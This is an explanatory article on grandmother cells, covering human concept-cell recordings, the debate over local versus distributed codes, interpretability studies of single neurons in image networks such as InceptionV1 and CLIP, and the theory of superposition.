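# Grandmother cells and the interpretation of single neurons in artificial networks

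## Grandmother cells and the recordings from human brains

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one concept, such as a particular person's grandmother, and represents that concept by itself. Neuroscientists have argued about such cells since about 1970. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's image and language models, have taken up the argument because they face a similar question about whether each part of a network represents one thing. Some of them hope to find parts that work like grandmother cells, while others use the grandmother cell as the standard example of what nobody should expect to find.

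### Neurons, activations and codes

A neuron in a brain is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells. An experimenter can place a fine wire beside the neuron, count its spikes and see which pictures or sounds raise the count. A neuron in an artificial network, also called a unit, is far simpler. The network consists of layers, and each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is a single number called the unit's activation.

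A group of neurons can represent a set of items in several ways. In a local code each item has its own neuron, while in a distributed code each item is a pattern over several neurons, each of which serves several items. With 100 on-off neurons, a local code can represent 100 items, while a distributed code has about 10^30 different patterns available. A sparse code, in which only a small share of the neurons is active for any one item, can still be distributed.

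Whether a code is local also depends on which items are being considered. The psychologists Plaut and McClelland (2010) illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* with a 1981 simulation of reading. One of its layers has a unit for each letter in each position, and the layer above has a unit for each word. The letter layer is a local code for letters but a distributed code for words, since "time" activates four letter units and many other words also activate each of those units.

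### Where the idea came from

Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traced the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in person, upside down or in caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

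Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly complex patterns. Konorski supposed that this progression continued up to "gnostic units" for faces, hands, places and the like, and he connected the idea with injuries that leave patients unable to recognise one class of things. Gross and his colleagues soon found cells in monkeys that fire to hands and to faces. However, even the most selective face cells usually also fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

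In 1972, Horace Barlow thought a single cell was too little to carry a percept and proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells represent each one. The name plays on William James's "pontifical" cell, the single cell to which all of consciousness would attach, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. Textbooks mostly used the grandmother cell as a straw man or a foil for theories of distributed coding.

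The idea bundles together several claims, which can be true or false separately:

- Selectivity: the unit responds to one concept and to nothing else.
- Invariance: the unit responds to the concept however it is presented, in a photograph, a drawing or a written name.
- Exclusivity: no other unit carries the concept.
- Causal role: the system recognises the thing because the unit fires, so that removing the unit and any duplicates would remove the recognition.

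The original idea did not require exclusivity, the claim that only one cell represents each person or object, which critics have often attacked. Lettvin's surgeon had to cut out thousands of cells, and Gross's definition allows many cells with identical responses, so losing one or two would not necessarily stop someone from recognizing their grandmother.

### The Jennifer Aniston unit

The best-known evidence comes from patients with epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Before operating, surgeons may implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and researchers can use this time to record from single neurons while the patient looks at pictures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, did this with eight patients in 21 sessions. The electrodes were in the medial temporal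 lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and that the brain needs to form lasting memories.

In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, together with some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second. The team then identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond and, as soon as possible, held a testing session with three to eight different views of each of those subjects. Testing sessions used about 89 pictures on average, showing some 14 people or things.

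They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single units (one neuron each) and 650 were multi-units, in which the spikes of several neurons are mixed together. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture. A response counted only if it exceeded the unit's resting rate by five standard deviations and contained at least two spikes. On average, each of those 132 units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

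To test for invariance, the team measured how well a unit's firing separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A unit passed if it did better for those pictures than for each of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed. Of these, 38 responded to a particular person and the rest to landmarks, animals or food. Eight of the 51 responded to two people, or to a person and an object. The team also tested written names in 18 of the sessions, and eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name.

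The most famous unit, in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It was otherwise almost silent. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume and the letters of her name, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. The images of Berry and the letters of her name have no shape or colour in common. Responses can also follow what the patient believes. A multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

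This is strong evidence of invariance. On selectivity, the paper gives three reasons for not claiming one cell per percept. Some units responded to more than one individual or object. The sessions were short and could sample only a tiny part of what a cell might respond to. Finding any effective pictures in so short a search also suggests that each cell responds to more than one class of picture.

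The first reason is a little weaker than it looks, because six of the eight units that responded to two concepts were multi-units, in which two neurons, each responding to one concept, could produce the same result. But the Aniston unit, tested again the next day, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

The experiment gives no direct evidence about the cells' causal role, because the researchers recorded the cells but did not switch them off. Evidence from brain damage counts against a causal role in seeing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues pointed out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally have no trouble perceiving images. They suggested that the cells matter for turning what we see into long-term memories.

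### How many concepts does one cell respond to?

A simple calculation illustrates the third reason. Suppose that a person knows 10,000 people, places and things, and that each cell stands for exactly one of them. A set of 94 pictures would then have a 0.94% chance of including a given cell's concept. About 9 of the 993 units should therefore respond, but the team found 132 that did.

That comparison is rough. The team deliberately chose pictures of familiar subjects, to which the brain may devote more cells, rather than drawing at random from what the patients knew. The 132 come from the testing sessions, for which the team had picked subjects that had already produced a response. Multi-units also have several chances of a hit. All of these raise the count, and it is hard to say how much of the fourteenfold gap they explain. Still, the surprise is widely shared. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed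 Representations*, a chapter that argues for some advantages of grandmother-cell coding, concedes that the hit rate in the human recordings "seems too high".

A similar calculation is strong evidence against exclusivity, the idea that only one neuron represents a given concept. The medial temporal lobe contains about a billion neurons. If exactly one of them represented Jennifer Aniston, a session with 47 units would have had about a 1 in 20 million chance of finding it. The recording team reached the same conclusion in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, writing that finding one such neuron strongly suggests that there are more.

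Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, replaced the rough comparison with a proper estimate. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. If a person's memory holds *U* items, a cell for exactly one of them has *a* = 1/*U*, and in a fully distributed code *a* is about 1/2. For a neuron that responds to *r* out of *S* pictures, and with every value of *a* equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

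*f*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *r*) × *a*^*r* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*),

where C(*S*, *r*) is the number of ways of choosing *r* pictures from *S*. One response in 100 pictures gives a curve that peaks at 1%, even if the cell is a true grandmother cell whose grandmother happened to be in the set. A single neuron therefore settles very little. The authors extended the method to whole sessions, so that the many neurons that responded to nothing also counted, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

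The most likely values of *a* lay between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, the average under the stricter definition of a response, a typical picture would activate about 5 million neurons. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them, so the code would be sparse but would not assign one concept to each cell.

Waydo and colleagues listed several ways in which the figure could mislead. Some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with representing objects, in which case the true value for the rest is higher. Familiar pictures and silent cells both bias the estimate upward. An electrode of the kind used in the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within its range, but recordings typically yield only one to five. For these reasons, they called their result an upper bound. They also allowed that the cells might instead signal that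 something is familiar or recent. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of perhaps several hundred things that the memory system is tracking at the time.

Collins and Jin disputed this analysis on the basis of the silent cells. The analysis assumed that all the neurons share one value of *a*. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, they dropped that assumption and fitted two populations to the 2005 data. They concluded that less than about 5% of the cells belong to a distributed code, and that the great majority respond so rarely that they could be grandmother cells, with enough of them to cover 100,000 categories or more. They estimated that the undetected silent cells number perhaps 30 times the cells reported. If the 993 units represent about 30,000 cells, the grandmother-cell prediction rises from 9 responses to about 280, and the observed responses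 no longer exceed it. A later analysis, *Two-population model for medial temporal lobe neurons* (2015), also concluded that the vast majority of the cells are almost silent.

One result from Waydo and colleagues' check of their own model fits the two-population account. The model predicted about 16 responsive units in a typical session. The experiments found about 8, which together responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicted for 16. A mixture of cells that respond often and cells that respond rarely would produce that pattern, but so would the repeated views of the same people, which the model treated as independent pictures. The estimate of 50 to 150 concepts per cell therefore depends on the assumption that the cells are alike, while the two-population account depends on a large number of cells whose preferred concepts nobody has observed.

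### Bowers and his critics

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that his colleagues had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In his version, a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and less strongly to similar ones, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold. A weak response to a second face therefore does not rule out a grandmother cell. *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* restates this account. Bowers is concerned with what a neuron codes for, which may be only some of the things it responds to.

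Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had never defined "codes for". They suggested it could mean that the knowledge of a thing is stored in the connections of one particular unit. Their simulation of reading works this way for words: if the unit for "time" is deleted, the network no longer treats "time" as a word. But this is a claim about causal role, and recordings of activity are poor evidence for it. An experimenter also can't show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli per cell might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if each cell responds to a single item and to at least 0.2% of all items, there can be at most 500 items, far too few for a human memory.

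Their main objection was that it is unclear what counts as "one thing". A grandmother is a clear enough case, but a tulip in a vase or the piece of toast someone ate on a certain morning is not. Nobody could recognise that piece of toast from earlier encounters with it, because there were none. A defender of local codes might assign a cell to toast in general, but toast comes in many kinds. However finely the defender divides them, some cell will group together things that need to be told apart in some situation. If instead every remembered slice has its own cell and all of these cells together recognise the next slice, the knowledge is spread over many cells and the code is no longer local.

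Bowers replied in 2010 that the theory covers only familiar things that a person can identify. McClelland would need a cell for one particular tulip only if he could tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and the vividness of this tulip may come from cells active at other levels of the visual system. Bowers has since made a similar objection to a 2017 experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who found that monkey neurons represent human faces jointly, with each neuron responding along a single dimension of facial appearance. The monkeys were shown faces they did not know, and no one had predicted dedicated cells for unfamiliar faces. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* makes the same objection to the wider body of evidence.

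The reply does deal with the toast, and the point about strangers' faces is fair. But if a cell may stand for any category the person knows, a cell that fires to both Aniston and Kudrow can be called a cell for the cast of *Friends*, and it is hard to see what pair of responses would count against the theory. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argued that local, sparse and distributed codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so it makes more sense to measure how sparse a code is than to label it. On current evidence, the brain may use distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones higher up.

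### Graded or all-or-none

Bowers's threshold works only if a cell fires more strongly to its own concept than to others. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, could examine this because they presented each stimulus 30 times, compared with six in earlier studies. The stimuli for each identity were three pictures of the person, the written name and the spoken name. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded.

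The responses were nearly binary, with most stimuli either driving a unit to about its maximum or leaving it at rest. When two pictures of the same person both triggered a response, its strength differed significantly in only 20% of pairs. Strength differed more often between a picture and a written name, in 35% of pairs, and timing differed in 44%.

Seven of the 35 units responded to more than one person, although each session tested only a handful of people. In an earlier data set from the same group, when a unit responded to pictures of two different people, the strength of its response differed in only 14% of the pairs. In the other pairs, the unit's firing could not be used to tell the two people apart, even with a threshold. Rey and colleagues concluded that the brain distinguishes them by which group of cells is active. They estimated that two pictures of the same person activate groups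 that overlap by about 80%, while pictures of two closely associated people, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, activate groups that overlap by about 4%. Bowers could answer that his theory is about visual recognition and these cells lie in the hippocampus and amygdala, but then he could not use the Jennifer Aniston unit as evidence for his theory either.

Neuroscientists now mostly call these neurons concept cells, a name that leaves open whether each is unique to its concept. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes them as building blocks of the memory for events, and contrasts them with the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the neocortex. Only a minority respond to both pictures and words. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a study of patients who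 learned a picture story, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. According to the study, any of the silent units might also have qualified if the right concept had come up.

Recent findings also differ on how much context affects these neurons. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found no sign that context changes how they respond. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that hippocampal responses to a word depend on the words before it. The invariance seen across photographs of an actress may not extend to words in running speech.

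## Single neurons that stand for concepts in image networks

Much of the disagreement about brain cells comes from missing data, which is less of a problem in artificial networks. Researchers can read every activation, show the network a million pictures, inspect the weights between neurons and delete any neuron.

Most of this work has used convolutional networks that classify photographs. A neuron in such a network is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of one number. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The designers give the output layer one neuron for each category. The dispute is about the neurons in the hidden layers before it, which nobody assigns a meaning.

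### Why study a network neuron by neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued for studying a network one neuron at a time. Most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, but such explanations are hard to make both precise and true. Claims about a few neurons are easier to test, because someone who understands how those neurons work together should be able to predict the effect of changing a weight. The paper compared this approach to the microscope, which gave biologists cells to study. Olah and his colleagues spent thousands of hours examining the neurons of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier.

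At the time, some researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others thought the reported examples were mistakes or that image networks recognise little more than texture.

Olah and colleagues' first claim is that features are the basic units of a neural network. They define a feature as a direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. They mostly discuss single neurons because these are often the most convenient directions to study. But they allow that other combinations sometimes work better, so their argument does not depend on grandmother cells existing.

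### Curve detectors and a dog-head detector

Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers a different orientation. The authors give seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

- Feature visualization: when a computer adjusts an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, curves appear.
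- Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
- Synthetic examples: the neuron responds to computer-drawn curves near its preferred angle, on various backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- Joint tuning: as an image rotates, one neuron gradually falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
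- Implementation: the neuron's weights form a recognisable method for finding curves. It receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors at each point along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.
- Use: the neurons in later layers that rely on it detect circles, spirals and other things with curves in them.
- Reconstruction: weights set by hand according to this understanding produce neurons that behave much like the originals.

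The arguments from weights have no counterpart in the human recordings. They show which inputs the neuron computes its response from and how the network uses that response, so they are evidence of the neuron's causal role as well as its selectivity. The neuron might still also respond to some rare, unrelated kind of image. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, sorted images by how strongly they activate these neurons and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. *Curve Circuits* (2021) rebuilt the neurons by hand, and the handmade versions approximated the learned ones across a range of sizes and angles.

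*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between these neurons. It used sparse autoencoders, a later method that extracts features from a whole layer.

ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. One of them, the dog-head detector, is invariant to orientation, which means it responds to a dog's head whichever way the head faces. Its visualization is a geometrically impossible jumble of dog parts, but the photographs that activate the neuron are of dog heads. Researchers can test the neuron further with a 3D model of a dog turned to different angles.

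InceptionV1 gets this result over several layers. It has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirror-image set for heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. A simpler method that could give the same result would be to look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues found that neurons for a head with a neck also depend on position, responding only when the head is on the correct side.

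Some neurons detect things that nobody had thought to name. One family responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A search that starts from a list of human concepts would miss these neurons.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The standard example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron does not seem to be detecting something that cats and cars share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights, because its visualizations contain whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car bodywork in others. The dog-head detector responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, but it is not polysemantic, because both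 are dog heads.

Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them links 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can interpret or adjust one pair separately from the rest. Olah and colleagues considered this a major obstacle to their programme.

The car example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network is able to tell apart the things they respond to. One layer in the middle of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, because the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can work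 out which one is present. A car therefore has something close to its own neuron in one layer and a distributed code in the next, so it makes little sense to ask which code the network as a whole uses.

Olah and colleagues concluded in an essay that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in the network's activation space, is understandable. They supported this with well-chosen examples but did not count how many neurons fit the description.

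### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and San Francisco

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, did provide a count, for CLIP, an OpenAI model whose neurons are much closer to the concept cells of the hippocampus. CLIP has one part that processes images and another that processes text, and it learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. The team examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image part, which receives text only as writing inside a picture.

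"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares a neuron in CLIP with the Halle Berry cell. The CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but it has a *Friends* neuron that fires for her.

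The team sampled 50 neurons from the layer and classified them by its own judgment. It found 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, though each of their meanings made sense, and the team could not yet explain the remaining 6%. An interpretable neuron is not necessarily specific to one person or thing.

Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activate a neuron for Donald Trump to varying degrees. Among images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump, including caricatures and campaign hats. The neuron also fired, more weakly, for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The strength of its response roughly tracked how closely someone was associated with Trump.

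The authors did not want to call such units grandmother neurons because each unit responds to a whole set of associated things. They also worried that the term "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into the units. They preferred to compare a unit to a topic, which covers words and images with related meanings.

The CLIP neurons most resemble grandmother cells in their invariance. They respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and writing, though the team found no case in which CLIP understood words in a non-Latin script. The resemblance is weaker on selectivity, because the Trump neuron's strongest responses are highly selective but its weaker ones are not. This pattern resembles Bowers's theory that recognition depends on a threshold. The human cells that Rey and colleagues recorded were much closer to all-or-none. But the measurements for the Trump neuron mainly show which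 images produce a given activation, and they don't establish how many pictures of Trump would fall below a threshold high enough to exclude Pence.

Exclusivity clearly fails in CLIP. Most of the people it recognises have no neuron of their own, and it represents them with combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, is part of how it represents Pence. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the researchers also found no San Francisco neuron, although CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows the city, and sometimes even which neighbourhood. They could not neatly break the city down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They supposed that the information lies along some direction or in a more complicated shape in the space of activations.

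A few neurons can still carry a lot of information. A simple classifier using an average of only three neurons per ImageNet category had the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. Some evidence also suggests that the neurons affect what the model does. A finance neuron responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and writing dollar signs across a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the photograph as a piggy bank. This doesn't prove that the finance neuron causes the error, because the dollar signs may well change the activations of other neurons too.

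In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht questions the comparison with the brain. She points out that CLIP has to turn images into high-level meanings to match them with captions. She finds it surprising that single neurons carry some of these meanings, but odd to liken those neurons to the Halle Berry cell, which is itself contentious. According to the notes, Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the human recordings, has since come to doubt that line of work.

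### The count depends on the measure

The images that activate a neuron most can make it look more selective than it is. Even if the top ten are all cats, the neuron may not respond to most cats. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, 2014) therefore looked for neurons that fire strongly for every member of a class and for nothing else. Such a neuron needs high precision, meaning that most images that activate it above a threshold belong to the class, and high recall, meaning that most images in the class activate it above that threshold.

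In one layer of 256 neurons, they found grandmother-like neurons for only a few of 20 classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They also measured how many neurons a simple classifier needs to reach 90% of its performance with all 256. It needed about 15 for people, 30 to 40 for most other classes, and 100 for cows and sofas. They concluded that the code is mostly distributed.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same neurons in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, was one of the authors. In one layer they tested 2,239 neurons:

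| Measure | What it requires | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index above 0.9 | A much higher average activation for one class than for the rest | 1,487 |
| Precision above 0.9 | More than 90% of the 60 most activating images from one class | 14 |
| Grandmother unit | Every image of one class above every other image | 0 |

The selectivity index is (*m* − *r*)/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and *r* is its average for all other classes. A neuron that is usually inactive can easily score highly on this index. For example, a neuron that averages 20 for butterflies and 1 for everything else scores 0.90, even if many of the butterflies don't activate it.

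Of the 60 images that most activated one neuron, 59 were Monarch butterflies. But 72 of the collection's 1,241 Monarchs did not activate it at all. When the researchers lowered the threshold to balance hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it were something else. This percentage is so high partly because fewer than one image in 500 was a Monarch. Even if a neuron exceeded its threshold for 90% of the Monarchs and only 10% of the other images, over 98% of the images above the threshold would be false alarms.

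Gale and colleagues also showed people the visualizations for each neuron and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. People consistently said yes for fewer than 5% of the neurons in the two hidden layers tested. This result conflicts less with the 76% for CLIP than it seems to, because participants were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a perfect curve detector would have failed.

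The same distinction resolves part of the broader criticism. Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown feature more common in Monarchs than in other things, and say that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. A neuron for orange-and-black wing patterns would be a poor detector of the category "Monarch" but could still have one clear meaning. The tests rule out grandmother cells for ImageNet categories among the neurons they examined, but not neurons with a single meaning. Anyone who proposes such a meaning should also test it against weak responses and missed examples.

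Bowers and his colleagues had earlier found units with perfect selectivity for letters or words in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. These units appeared when a network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. If items held in memory together share neurons, their patterns can blend and become ambiguous. Dedicated neurons prevent this, but they are less useful in an image classifier whose images rarely show a car and a dog together. Gale and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks were also far smaller, which might explain the difference in selectivity instead.

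### Deleting selective neurons

Selectivity would matter less if a network did not use its selective neurons. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set one neuron at a time to zero in three image classifiers and measured how much performance fell. Deleting a highly selective neuron generally did no more harm than deleting an unselective one. In one network, deleting more selective neurons did less harm, mainly in the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading, but noted that they had measured only selectivity for classes and that the result might not hold for other features.

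Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that deleting a neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They deleted a neuron that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one kind of scene lowers the average over all 365 by only 0.06 points. Deleting a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

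The classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the deleted neurons appeared to detect, and deleting neurons harmed particular classes more than deleting random directions did. This is good evidence that individual neurons have specific effects, even though the largest drop among 365 classes will often look substantial by chance. It is weaker evidence that any neuron is indispensable, since accuracy for a class usually became very low only after the team had removed 10 to 15 well-chosen neurons. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) likewise found that many other neurons in a layer can make up for a missing one.

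Deleting neurons also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective ones. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need to learn it and sometimes perform better with less of it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity has a more limited role, helping during the first stages of learning. The bed neuron can therefore matter in one network even if another works without one.

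### Neurons and random directions

If features are directions, a single neuron might be no more meaningful than any other direction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activate individual neurons with the images that score highest along random directions. Images of both kinds appeared to group by theme, such as digits with the same kind of stroke. They concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations and not to individual neurons. But they judged the images by eye and looked only at the highest-scoring ones, which can make almost any direction look coherent.

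Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a measurement. They used images in which people had marked the location of about 1,200 concepts, from colours to whole objects. For each neuron, they compared the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% with the places where each concept appeared. The score was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area they covered. A neuron counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04.

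They then rotated the space of activations, replacing each of the 256 neurons in a layer with a random mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Neurons are therefore much better aligned with human concepts than random directions are. The threshold is very lenient, though. Gale and colleagues checked the three neurons with the best scores for buses in other networks and found that they were poor bus detectors. The experiment is stronger evidence for the comparison between neurons and random directions than for the labels on particular neurons.

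*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) suggests why neurons have this advantage. Rotation made neurons harder to interpret in layers with an activation function, the simple function each neuron applies to its sum, but not in layers without one. An activation function works on each neuron separately, which could lead training to line features up with neurons.

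## Superposition, or more features than neurons

If training tends to align features with neurons, polysemantic neurons need an explanation. The usual one is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to respond to several. An older example from neuroscience helps explain what a network gains and loses from superposition.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

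Suppose a network processes objects that each have one of four shapes and one of four colours, which makes 16 possible objects. Simon Thorpe used a similar example in 1989 to compare local and distributed codes. Olah (2023) retells it in *Distributed Representations* with neurons that are either on or off.

| Code | Neurons needed | What a later neuron can pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | Any set of objects |
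| Separate neurons for shapes and colours | 8 | Any colour, any shape or any single object, but not every set |
| Dense: a four-digit binary number for each object | 4 | Any single object, but usually not a colour or a shape |

A later neuron here fires if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. With the local code, it can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. No choice of weights makes this possible with the eight-neuron code. A black circle and a white triangle together use the weights for black, white, circle and triangle, and so do a black triangle and a white circle. The two pairs have the same total, so if both objects in one pair pass the threshold, at least one in the other pair must too.

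With the dense code, a later neuron can still recognise one object by giving positive weights to the neurons that should be on and negative weights to the rest. But the four green objects could have any four of the 16 binary numbers, and for most choices no threshold on a weighted sum separates them from the other twelve objects.

Olah argues that the eight-neuron code and the dense code follow two different strategies, rather than differing only in how distributed they are. The eight-neuron code uses composition, which describes an object by independent parts, as the letter units in Plaut and McClelland's reading simulation do for words. The dense code uses superposition, which gives unrelated items overlapping patterns.

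The two strategies compete for the same capacity. Eight on-off neurons have 2^8 = 256 possible patterns. Eight features that can occur in any combination use all 256. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 256 items. A distributed code therefore gains the ability to generalise to new combinations at the expense of storing more features than neurons, and vice versa, although people often credit distributed codes with both.

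Networks can still mix the two, because most features are absent most of the time and many combinations never occur. The network can use the unused patterns to represent more features. In another of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square. Each neuron is polysemantic, but the sum A + B still has a clear meaning.

### Training a network to share dimensions

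Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, investigated whether training leads networks to use superposition. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they invented some and trained very small networks to compress and rebuild them:

1. Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features with a high *S* are rare, or sparse.
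2. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, by computing *h* = *Wx*. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents one feature.
3. It rebuilds the list as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a learned constant, or bias, for each feature.
4. Training reduces the loss, *L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs. The importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts.

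A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network represents more than *m* features, some of their directions must therefore overlap. An active feature then adds a false signal, called interference, to the features it overlaps with. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference.

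*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features in two dimensions, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then *W*ᵀ*Wx* is (1, −½, −½). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel out, and the network gives the same output as when no features are active.

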